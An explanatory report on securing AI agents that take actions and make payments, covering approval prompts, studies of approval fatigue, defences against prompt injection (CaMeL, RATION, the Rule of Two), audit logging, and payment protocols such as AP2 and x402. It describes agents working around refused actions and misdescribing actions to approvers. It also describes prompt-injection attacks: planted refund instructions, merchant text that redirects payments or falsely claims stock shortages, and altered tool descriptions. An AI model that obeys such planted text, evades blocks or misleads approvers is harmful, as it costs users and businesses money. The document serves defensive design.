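Stanford requires human approval for spending, deletions, external communications, permission changes, publishing, deployments and updates to its main record systems. The number of approval prompts depends on the agent's tasks.

In this example, the shop's agent makes 300 calls in a day: 210 reads, 84 ordinary writes and 6 payments or deletions. The last column is based on an assumed one minute per proper check.

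| What needs approval | Prompts | Calls nobody reviews | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 300 | None | 5 hours |
| Every change | 90 | 210 reads | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Payments and deletions | 6 | 210 reads and 84 writes | 6 minutes |

Six prompts are manageable, but requiring approval only for payments and deletions would not prevent the leak from the wiki to the support ticket. An ordinary write can also be an email that sends a confidential file to a stranger. Stanford's list would require approval for that email. It would also require approval for most of the other 84 writes, bringing the total much closer to 90 prompts than to 6, because nearly everything this agent changes is either a message to a customer or an entry in the shop's records.

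The shop can do better by considering the circumstances of each action as well as its type. A reply to a customer who wrote in, with no attachment and no material from the shared drive, could go out without approval. A message with an attachment, or to an address the shop has never used, would wait for approval. If 12 of the 84 writes were messages that had to wait, the day would have 18 prompts. The shop could also group routine record changes into one list for an employee to review at the end of the day, provided it can undo them. Stanford recommends batching, rate limits and rollback plans alongside approval.

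### How people respond to approval requests

All of this assumes that the person reads the request, and the evidence suggests that many people don't read carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, which supports keeping prompts for such actions.

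Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative. They may reject some plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught 6 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would hardly have improved on the classifier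 alone.

At those rates, an employee who sees 90 prompts during the shop's day would have roughly a 12% chance of stopping one bad payment placed at random among them. An employee who sees only the 6 would have a 17% chance, so cutting the number of prompts helps, but not by much.

The shop might do better than that. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and were reading technical commands, which are harder to judge than a refund. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison and was about to make that product's automatic mode the default. It has since announced that the mode will become the default in most Claude apps too. Even so, the company advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

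Yan's main experiment gave everyday tasks to 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. They let the assistant phone the airport in 88% of cases, read their bank transactions in 35%, and post publicly that they were travelling in 21%.

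Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but Yan's participants faced few prompts and could understand every one. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. A traveller might welcome a $12 insurance policy that the assistant proposed without being asked, and no real money was at stake.

Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the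 comparison isn't fully randomised, and the study doesn't establish why the group was so lenient. The results still give organisations a reason to set "never" rules centrally rather than rely on employees to write them.

People who tire of approval prompts find ways around them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The sample contains only reported cases, so it can't show how often automatic approval ends badly. But an organisation that asks its staff to approve 90 actions a day should expect some staff to look for the setting that turns the prompts off, and should lock it.

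### What the approver needs to see

When an approval prompt shows only a command, the approver has to work out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The name of Stripe's general write tool doesn't show what a particular call will do either.

A useful prompt for the shop might read: "Refund $48.00, the full price, to the card used for order 1042. Employee's request: 'refund order 1042'. Earlier refunds on this order: none. The shop can't recall the money afterwards." The approver can compare the action with the request, see the amount and the recipient, and know that a mistake will be permanent. If the agent read a customer's message before proposing the refund, the prompt should include that, because the idea may have come from the customer.

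The gateway should fetch these details from Stripe and the shop's order system. If it relies on the agent's description instead, a manipulated agent can describe a refund to a stranger as "a routine correction". Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for the same reason, and a tired employee is probably at least as easy to persuade as a classifier.

An approval should cover only the exact call shown to the approver. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $48 and then send $480. The gateway can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved inputs and checking it against the call's inputs just before execution. The approval should also expire, since an employee may refund the order by hand while the agent's request is still waiting.

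An agent that is refused an action may look for another way to reach the same goal. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for "not this action" and "not this approach". The second would stop an agent from replacing a refused refund with store credit. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the agent is instructed not to work around a block, and control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired.

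### Separating instructions from data

Because people miss so much, researchers have tried to build agents in which planted text can do little even if nobody notices it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and plans the tool calls. The other reads untrusted material but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or an order number. If a complaint contains an instruction to refund every order, the model that reads it cannot issue refunds, and the plan has no step for them.

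Later designs vary this idea. Salerno and colleagues describe one by Kravchenko and colleagues that reads untrusted data in a temporary copy of the conversation, returns a checked and structured result, and deletes the copy. Twin Agent also separates reading outside content from the power to act. DRIFT and Progent check calls against security policies instead.

All the designs that fix a plan in advance work poorly when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. "Refund order 1042" is easy to plan, but the right steps for "Deal with today's tickets" depend on what the tickets contain. Even when the plan is fixed, planted text can corrupt a value used in it. For example, a complaint that gives a false order number could lead to a refund on the wrong order without adding a step to the plan.

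In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared these designs with their own, using released code where it existed and rebuilding the other systems. AgentDojo is an established test of agents under prompt injection. AgentDyn's open-ended tasks force the agent to change its plan as it goes. DTap covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks that another AI agent devised. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack.

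| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 58.2% | 53.7% / 55.1% | 38.7% / 65.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.8% | 0.2% / 1.1% | 28.4% / 58.3% |
| Twin Agent | 0.7% / 35.7% | 0.3% / 4.1% | 20.5% / 54.9% |
| DRIFT | 9.2% / 68.1% | 5.4% / 30.1% | 29.2% / 58.5% |
| Progent | 7.1% / 64.3% | 2.2% / 4.1% | 31.1% / 63.4% |
| RATION | 0.0% / 76.9% | 1.4% / 57.3% | 16.5% / 69.1% |

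CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the AgentDyn result is less meaningful because the agent finished almost none of the work there. Even without attacks, it completed none of AgentDyn's tasks and about half as many of AgentDojo's as an undefended agent did. CaMeL's approach is still attractive for a narrow, repetitive job that an organisation can plan in advance, but it leaves too many tasks unfinished to suit a general assistant.

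The undefended rates are a poor guide to current products. Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an old model, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, partly because they needed a model on which attacks still worked. Newer models can be much harder to manipulate. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in automatic mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. The Claude models resisted almost as well with the mode switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the mode. However, the attackers had prepared their texts against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the ones under test, so the zero success rate overstates how well the Claude models resist attacks.

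### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Podala Narasimha describes it, lets an agent's session have any two of three properties: it reads material that outsiders can write, it can reach sensitive data or use special privileges, and it can send information out or alter records. If a session needs all three, a person has to approve what it does. The rule needs no special software.

The three properties resemble Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule also covers damage other than leaks. The shop's refund agent has all three because it reads customers' complaints, can issue refunds and changes records in Stripe. The shop could remove the first property by giving the agent only an order number and a reason that the customer picks from a menu. The agent would then never see a customer's own words and could issue small refunds without asking anyone.

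Nobody can give a general figure for how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it prevents, because both depend on which property an organisation removes. Podala Narasimha, who builds the rule into his own framework, reports no measurements. The rule's limits are fairly clear from its design. An agent that reads and answers strangers' emails complies if it has no sensitive access, but an attacker could still make it send customers insults or false promises. Starting a new session gives little protection if the agent keeps notes, because text planted in one session can affect what it does in a later one. The rule also does nothing to stop an agent like Andrew's, which cancelled a stranger's gym booking with no attacker involved.

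The rule's most awkward problem is that many useful agents need all three properties, so they still depend on human approval, with all its weaknesses.

### RATION's limits on each task

RATION, which Du and colleagues built at Perplexity and Purdue University, sets limits for each task before the agent begins. A model reads the user's request and turns it into constraints on tool calls. For "refund order 1042", it might let the agent refund only that order's charge, and only once. RATION then adds limits based on earlier tasks of the same kind: which tools they used, how many calls and writes they made, and how much text they processed. Ordinary software then checks every call without using a language model, so instructions planted in text the agent reads can't manipulate the check.

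The software judges each call individually and also keeps a running total, because a series of permitted actions can add up to harm. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline.

RATION blocks any call that breaks a constraint from the user's request or uses a tool outside the usual set. Its limits on quantity are less strict. Each is set so that about 95% of earlier harmless runs would have stayed within it. When an agent reaches a limit, RATION holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. If refund tasks normally need at most 4 writes, the limit goes from 4 to 6, then 9, then 13.5. An agent that ignored every warning could pass 100 writes after eight warnings. For payments, an organisation should make the limit a hard stop or send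 the call to a person, an option Du and colleagues suggest.

Most of the protection came from the constraints in the user's request. On AgentDyn, those alone cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. The usual set of tools then lowered the rate to 5.9%, and the limits on quantity lowered it to 1.4%, though this last step also reduced the share of tasks completed from 63.6% to 57.3%. An organisation that can't run the whole system could therefore get much of the benefit by setting the recipient, the amount and the number of actions before the agent reads anything. This works only if the request is specific, because one like "Deal with today's tickets" gives the software almost nothing to enforce.

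Du and colleagues also tested their system, RATION, against attack methods that rewrite the planted text after each failure. On DTap's telecoms tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% with fixed attacks to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with another. Most of these attacks worked through tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the approved descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. Trusting tool descriptions is unsafe in practice, because the malicious server in the WhatsApp experiment changed its description after installation. RATION therefore needs the daily comparison of tool lists that a good access review already includes.

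The results are promising, but the system's own developers produced them using simulated services. Across all of DTap, about one attack in six still succeeded. That is far too many for a connector that can empty an account, so an organisation would still need narrow permissions and a limit on the total loss.

### What a log must record

When one of these controls fails, somebody has to find out what happened. Many MCP servers keep no log or record very little, according to the NSA. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.) Stanford asks for what changed, when, and under which agent's identity. Those items identify the action but don't explain it. Cheng and colleagues add the decisions, escalations and human responses along the way. For the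 refund of order 1042, a complete record would look like this:

| What to record | In the refund | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The employee's words, account and the time | Whether anyone asked for a refund |
| The agent | Its identity, model, instructions and tool descriptions | Whether something had changed since the last review |
| Material the model read | The complaint and the list of charges | Whether planted text came before the call |
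| The proposed call | The tool, the charge and the amount | What the agent tried to do |
| The checks | The result of each rule, the risk score and the policy's version | Why the gateway let the call through |
| The approval | Who answered, what the screen showed and how long they took | Whether the approver could have spotted the mistake |
| The outcome | The duplicate key, Stripe's reply and the refund's number | Whether the money moved, and how many times |

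All the entries need a shared reference number because they come from different systems. Without one, an investigator would have to match the employee's message to Stripe's record by time alone, which is unreliable when an agent makes several calls a second.

The gateway should write a log entry before it sends the call and another when the reply arrives. If the connection fails in between, the log will have an entry for the attempt but none for the outcome, and the shop will know to look for the refund in Stripe. The gateway should also log refused calls, because a burst of them may be the first sign that someone is attacking the agent.

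A hash can prove that a stored complaint is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover the complaint from the hash. For payments and deletions, the shop therefore has to keep the complaint's text, so the log holds private data and needs its own access limits and deletion dates. The log should never contain access tokens. Cheng and colleagues would also keep the model's reasoning, which can help an investigator but may not accurately explain the model's choice.

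The agent must not be able to change or delete the log, because a manipulated agent could then remove the evidence, as in the security agencies' firewall log example. The shop can test the whole arrangement each month by asking an employee who wasn't involved in a particular refund to work out, from the log alone, who wanted it and why it went through.

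## Payment connectors: limiting what an agent can spend

Approval prompts and automatic checks both let some bad payments through, so an organisation that gives an agent access to money also has to limit how much those payments can cost in total. The right limits depend on what the agent pays for, since a buyer can often return a mistaken card purchase but may never recover a transfer to a stranger's bank account.

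### Four ways an agent handles money

An agent may buy goods for a consumer, pay a company's invoices, refund customers or pay for online services it uses while working, such as a database that charges for each search.

| Payment | What can go wrong | Can the payer get the money back? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying for a consumer | The agent picks a fraudulent seller, orders the wrong item or orders twice | Often, through a return or a card dispute |
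| Paying invoices | A forged invoice or false bank details send the money to a criminal; the agent misreads the amount or pays twice | An honest supplier will usually return an overpayment; a criminal won't, and the bank may be unable to recall a transfer |
| Issuing refunds | The agent refunds the wrong customer, refunds too much, or believes an invented complaint | Usually only if the customer cooperates |
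| Paying for online services | The agent repeats a paid request in a loop, or pays an attacker's address | Sometimes, if it paid by card; rarely, if it paid in cryptocurrency |

Small payments can add up quickly when software makes them. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 100 requests a second at one cent each, it spends €3,600 an hour, even though no single payment would worry anyone.

It's fairly easy to write a rule against a wrong payee or amount, but much harder to write one against a permitted purchase that the user didn't want. Suppose an employee asks for printer paper for under €50, and the agent buys a €49 box from a genuine seller when the same paper was available for €30. Or an agent might pay a real supplier the correct amount while the company is withholding payment over a faulty delivery. To catch either mistake, a checker would need to know why the agent chose to pay.

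### AP2 and its mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the protocol is needed because existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, which is no longer true when an agent makes the purchase.

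AP2 replaces the click with mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, and to others that process the payment. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

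If the user is present, a purchase follows these steps in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

1. The agent chooses products, and the merchant signs an order that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed order, so neither mandate will work for a different one.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the user the purchase and obtains approval and a signature.
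4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed. Its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to that order and takes the payment.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

A user can also authorise a purchase in advance, for example by asking the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The user approves "open" mandates that state the conditions. When the agent finds a match, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the companies receiving them check the purchase against the conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which the open mandate lets the agent spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour, and the agent closes it thirteen seconds later with a $199 purchase.

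If the signatures are valid, nobody has altered the purchase since it was signed, and the merchant can show that it matches an approval. That approval may not come directly from the user, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user. The open mandate in the example carries such a provider's key. The merchant can then prove that the provider vouched for the user's approval, but this proof is only as reliable as the provider.

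A valid signature also doesn't show that nobody manipulated the agent's reasoning. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security study of AP2, points out that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides. If a dishonest listing leads the agent to choose the wrong product, the user may sign a valid mandate for it.

AP2 also relies on agents to follow some of its rules. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless it received a rejection receipt for the first attempt. This rule stops the agent from buying several things with one permission. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates should keep their own record of which ones an agent has already used.

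### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's single-use token

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol restricts the payment credential itself. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* and OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* together describe a purchase in ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the merchant. The session holds the items, the delivery details and the payment information.
2. The customer reviews the order and clicks "Buy".
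3. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment company, along with an allowance that sets the maximum amount, the currency, the merchant, the checkout session and an expiry time.
4. The payment company returns a token that works only within that allowance.
5. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to take the payment.

The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* allows one merchant to charge up to $100 for one session. A thief who stole the resulting token couldn't spend it at another shop, and the merchant couldn't use it for a monthly subscription. This is much safer than typing a card number into a web page, because anyone who copies the number can try it elsewhere.

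Stripe's version, the shared payment token, has similar limits. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction's total and can revoke the token at any time. The seller may also receive estimates of whether the card is stolen, whether a bot is using it and whether the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, but none of these estimates measures whether the customer wanted the product.

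The token therefore protects the customer mainly from misuse after the agent has chosen a product. If a false product description leads the agent to a $120 coat when the customer would have preferred the $80 one, the agent can still create a token for exactly $120. In this process, only the customer could catch the mistake, when deciding whether to click "Buy".

### Credentials from Visa and Mastercard

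A card network can also issue a credential for an agent's purchase. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for some US subscribers. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how it works:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
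3. The user approves with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of the approval.
4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
5. The merchant charges the token without receiving the real card details, and the agent doesn't receive them either.

The token has the same parts as a card, so it works with existing checkouts and merchants don't need to adopt a new protocol. A merchant's fraud software may still reject the purchase because an agent made it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes.

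The fingerprint check is good evidence that the cardholder approved a particular order, but not that they read it carefully or that the agent described the alternatives honestly. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, product category or time. Those limits would then have to replace the cardholder's review of each order.

Mastercard has another system, Verifiable Intent, that records what a user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as evidence for settling disputes after a purchase, and points out that it can't prevent a bad purchase.

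### Paying by machine with x402

The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets software pay for online services. Its name comes from 402, the web's code for "Payment Required". Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that payments use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, documentation for a software tool, describes the exchange as "pay-and-retry". In outline:

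1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a share price.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent's wallet authorises the payment, and the agent repeats the request with proof attached.
4. The server checks the payment and sends the data.

The agent can use a service it has just discovered, without opening an account or entering a card number. But a company would normally check who the supplier is when opening an account. An agent that can pay any server that requests payment could pay an attacker's server for worthless data, and there is no card network to handle a dispute.

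A completed payment proves that someone who controlled the wallet authorised the transfer. Gong argues that the parties also need to know who authorised the agent, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered. Another system can supply some of this information. In one AP2 sample, for instance, mandates record the user's conditions and x402 moves the money.

| Design | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
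|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A user, or a provider acting for one, approved this purchase or conditions that cover it | That the agent chose without manipulation |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The charge is within the token's amount, merchant and time limits | That the limits match what the customer wanted |
| Card-network token in ChatGPT Wallet | The cardholder passed a security check for this order | That the cardholder read it, or that the agent's information was true |
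| x402 | The wallet authorised a payment | That its owner wanted the service, or that the seller delivered it |

### What security tests of AP2 found

*Whispers of Wealth* was the first study to publish prompt-injection attacks on AP2. One attack changed how the agent ranked products, and the other obtained another user's payment information. As Louck and colleagues point out, the study included ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes, and no attack-free trials for comparison. It showed that the attacks were possible but gave little indication of how often they work.

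Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample software that comes with AP2 version 0.2. They set up 51 fictional customers and a dishonest merchant who controlled the text of product descriptions. The merchant tried three kinds of attack:

| Effect of the merchant's text | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| The order gained an extra item, a different price or a false total | 50 | 56% |
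| The agent chose a more expensive product because of a claim about it | 90 | 73% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable. The first two attacks ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small, cheap model that AP2's sample uses by default, and the third ran on its successor. The researchers also improved their wording over several rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 60% and then 90%. The results show what a persistent attacker can do to a demonstration system with a weak model. A company that built a product from that sample with few changes would have reason to worry.

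The third attack is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction. The merchant falsely claims, for example, that the cheaper product is out of stock or that the more expensive one has replaced it. A model trained to ignore planted instructions may still believe this. The signed order then looks normal because it lists a real product at its advertised price.

This attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, with success rates from 23% to 73%. Paying for a more capable model didn't reliably help, since the attack succeeded 67% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded 41% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and only 1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Like a careful buyer, Claude sometimes offered to check availability with the merchant or suggested a third product.

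A human shopper might also believe a false stock notice, so part of this is ordinary fraud. The scale is different with agents, because one sentence in a listing can influence every agent that reads it.

Louck and colleagues also tried the third attack on Google's own consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same claim on a web page. Two weaker wordings succeeded in 7 and 11 of 12 trials, and a page without such a claim never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, and the assistant only recommended products and did not buy them, but the results still show why an organisation should test an agent with text on web pages as well as text in the chat.

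### Which limits stopped the attacks

AP2's mandates can carry a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues checked these limits against successful attacks on 27 models from several companies:

| What the attack did | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 stopped all of them |
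| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The maximum stopped none |
| Steered the agent to a dearer product | 567 | A maximum at the expected price stopped all of them; a generous one stopped none |

Two simple limits would therefore have prevented most of the direct theft. The AP2 sample for purchases made in the user's absence sets both, but the sample for purchases with the user present leaves them empty, so a developer who starts from that one has to add them.

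The last row shows how much the user's choice of maximum matters. A user who knows that the right headphones cost $80 can set the maximum at $80, but one who writes "up to $200, to be safe" lets a dishonest merchant take up to $120 more.

Louck and colleagues built a defence that compares the signed order with the listing the agent saw. It blocked the forged lookups and orders without false alarms, but it accepted all 68 orders in which the merchant had only influenced the agent's choice. To catch those, it also compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the request and asks the user to approve any extra cost. This flagged all 68, though the prompt helps only if the user reads it. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. The user hadn't stated a budget in any of those 16, so asking for one at the start would avoid most of these prompts.

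In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked at AP2 version 0.2 more broadly. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own with five arrangements of agents and tools. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high severity and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The ratings combine the technical severity of a flaw with features of the agent, such as its autonomy, so they don't measure how often an attack would happen or succeed.

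In a marketplace, a single company deals with the agent while many sellers supply the goods. The user may approve a mandate that names the marketplace without knowing which seller will fill the order. A payee list protects the user much less here, because allowing the marketplace can amount to allowing every seller on it. If the buyer's and merchant's agents share a tool server, an attacker who compromises it can influence both sides of the purchase, so the merchant's data would be a poor check on the buyer's agent.

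### Evidence from agents that buy things

There is much less evidence from real purchases than from attacks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that Meta promotes shopping as a main feature of its Muse agent, which has more than 10 million users. But DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, and Amazon blocked Muse shortly after its release.

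OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, but Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reports that the company later shifted towards merchants' own apps and product discovery. Because agents have made so few purchases, companies have had little chance to learn how often agents buy the wrong thing or what those mistakes cost.

In simulations, Louck and colleagues gave two other agent systems a choice between a cheaper and a more expensive product. Neither system switched to the more expensive one in 30 trials without a misleading claim, but with the claim, one switched in all 30 and the other in 29. The agents could evidently follow a simple preference for the lower price when nobody interfered. Choosing between two products is far easier than searching hundreds of listings with different delivery costs and return policies, so the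 result is weak evidence of how agents would handle everyday shopping.

An organisation can collect better evidence by starting with cheap, returnable purchases and counting the agent's mistakes. It should be cautious about a clean record, because an agent that makes 100 purchases without an error could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3%. After 300 purchases without an error, that upper limit falls to about 1%. A short trial can therefore support a small budget much better than a large one.

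### A worked example of spending limits

Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to €200 each. An attacker manipulates the agent into sending €190 to an unknown account eight times a day, and nobody notices for five days.

| Limits in force | Bad payments per day | Loss after five days |
|---|---|---|
| €200 per payment | 8 | €7,600 |
| €200 per payment and €500 per day | 2 | €1,900 |
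| Both, plus approval for new payees | None, unless somebody approves the account | Nothing, unless somebody approves the account |

The limit per payment doesn't help because every payment is below it. The daily cap allows two payments, which total €380, and blocks the third because it would bring the total to €570. The rule on new payees holds the first payment until a person has looked at the account.

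The payee rule is the most effective of the three against this attack, but it wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying a supplier the company already uses. It also fails if an attacker can replace an approved supplier's bank details. The company should therefore treat a supplier whose account number has changed as a new payee.

The daily cap limits losses from any cause, including honest errors, and lets the company plan for a maximum loss, which is the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices the problem. With a €500 cap, the company could lose about €500 if an employee checks the account every morning, or up to €15,000 if the bookkeeper checks it once a month.

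Separate caps for each payee need an overall cap as well. The payments vendor Dakota explains in its documentation that without one, each payee added to a list increases the total an agent can spend. With a daily limit of €500 per payee, an agent could spend €5,000 a day across ten payees.

The most useful limits also vary with the kind of payment:

| Payment | Limits to set first |
|---|---|
| Buying for a consumer | A budget for the particular request, one order per request and an early expiry |
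| Paying invoices | Approved bank accounts only, and an amount that matches the purchase order |
| Issuing refunds | Original card only, no more than the original charge and a daily total |
| Paying for online services | Approved services only, a small balance and a limit on the number of requests |

The daily total is particularly important for refunds. If the online shop's agent follows a planted instruction to refund 1,000 old orders of $48 each, every refund stays within its original charge, and the shop loses $48,000. A daily total of $500 would stop the agent after ten refunds.

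### Putting the limits into software

AP2 can express most of the worked example. Its amount range sets a maximum per payment, and its payee list excludes unknown merchants. A budget limits total spending under a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly.

However, that budget applies to the whole life of the mandate, and AP2 defines no separate daily limit. With a €2,500 budget for a five-day week, the agent could make 13 payments of €190 on Monday and spend €2,470. A company that wants a daily cap could issue a €500 mandate each morning and have it expire that evening.

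The units need checking too. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, so €200 is 20000. But one of its short examples shows 100.50, and its budget example uses 1000.00 with no mention of cents. If one program writes a limit in cents and another reads it in euros, a €200 limit becomes €20,000. The safest check is to attempt a payment just above the limit in a test account and confirm that the system refuses it.

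A maximum per payment is easy to enforce because the software only has to look at one payment. A budget is harder because the software has to keep a running total and check every payment against it. Farigate, a small company that sells software for checking agents' payments, says its product records AP2 budgets and limits on repeated use but doesn't yet enforce them. A company that saw "budget" in an AP2 mandate could easily assume that the limit was being enforced.

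Even a running total can fail if two payments arrive together. Suppose the agent has €200 left and sends two requests for €190 at the same moment. If the software checks both before it subtracts either, it will approve €380. It should reserve the money as soon as it approves a request and release it if the payment fails. It should do the same for scheduled payments, which Dakota counts against the budget for the period when they fall due.

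### Preventing duplicate payments

A spending cap limits the cost of repeated payments but doesn't prevent them. To prevent them, the sender can attach an idempotency key, which lets the payment company refuse a repeat just as a gateway does. OpenAI's payment specification includes such a key and defines an error for a request that reuses a key with different details. That error could reveal that an agent changed the amount between attempts.

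For invoices, ordinary software should build the key from the supplier's identity and the invoice number. If two employees forward the same invoice to the agent, both requests will have the same key and only one payment will go through. The software should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, or it will treat "INV-1042" and "INV 1042" as two debts. If the company pays in instalments, the key can also include the instalment number.

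A key won't catch a bill that a supplier sends again under a new invoice number. To find these duplicates, the company can compare each bill's supplier, amount and delivery with earlier payments, and ask an employee about close matches. It should also keep its own list of paid invoices, because a payment company may eventually delete old keys.

Single-use tokens also offer some protection, since a merchant can't charge the same token for a second purchase. But an agent that no longer has a record of its first order can open a new checkout and get a new token. The application should therefore link each purchase to the user's original request and ask the user before buying the same thing again.

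### Separating the requester from the approver

Accounting departments have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it, so that one dishonest or mistaken employee cannot send money alone. An agent needs the same separation, especially when it handles invoices, because a forged one can affect everything the agent does next.

In a company with a small finance team, the work could be divided like this:

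1. The agent reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery record, and drafts the payment.
2. An employee who didn't request the payment checks those records and approves it.
3. A different employee handles new suppliers and changes to bank details, and confirms them by phoning a number the company already had on file.
4. The payment system refuses any payment that lacks the approval, whatever the agent sends.

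The phone number matters because a forged invoice may include the criminal's own number. The agent should not have permission to add suppliers or edit their accounts. If it could both create a payee and pay it, a single successful deception could send money to a criminal.

A second agent is a poor substitute for a second human approver. If both agents use the same model and read the same invoice, text that deceives one will probably deceive the other. A fixed rule that compares the invoice amount with the purchase order is more independent, because it doesn't depend on the invoice's wording.

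The owner of a one-person business can't divide the work between employees, but can still approve payments in the bank's own app instead of in the agent's chat window. The bank's app shows the actual account and amount, whereas a manipulated agent could misdescribe them in the chat.

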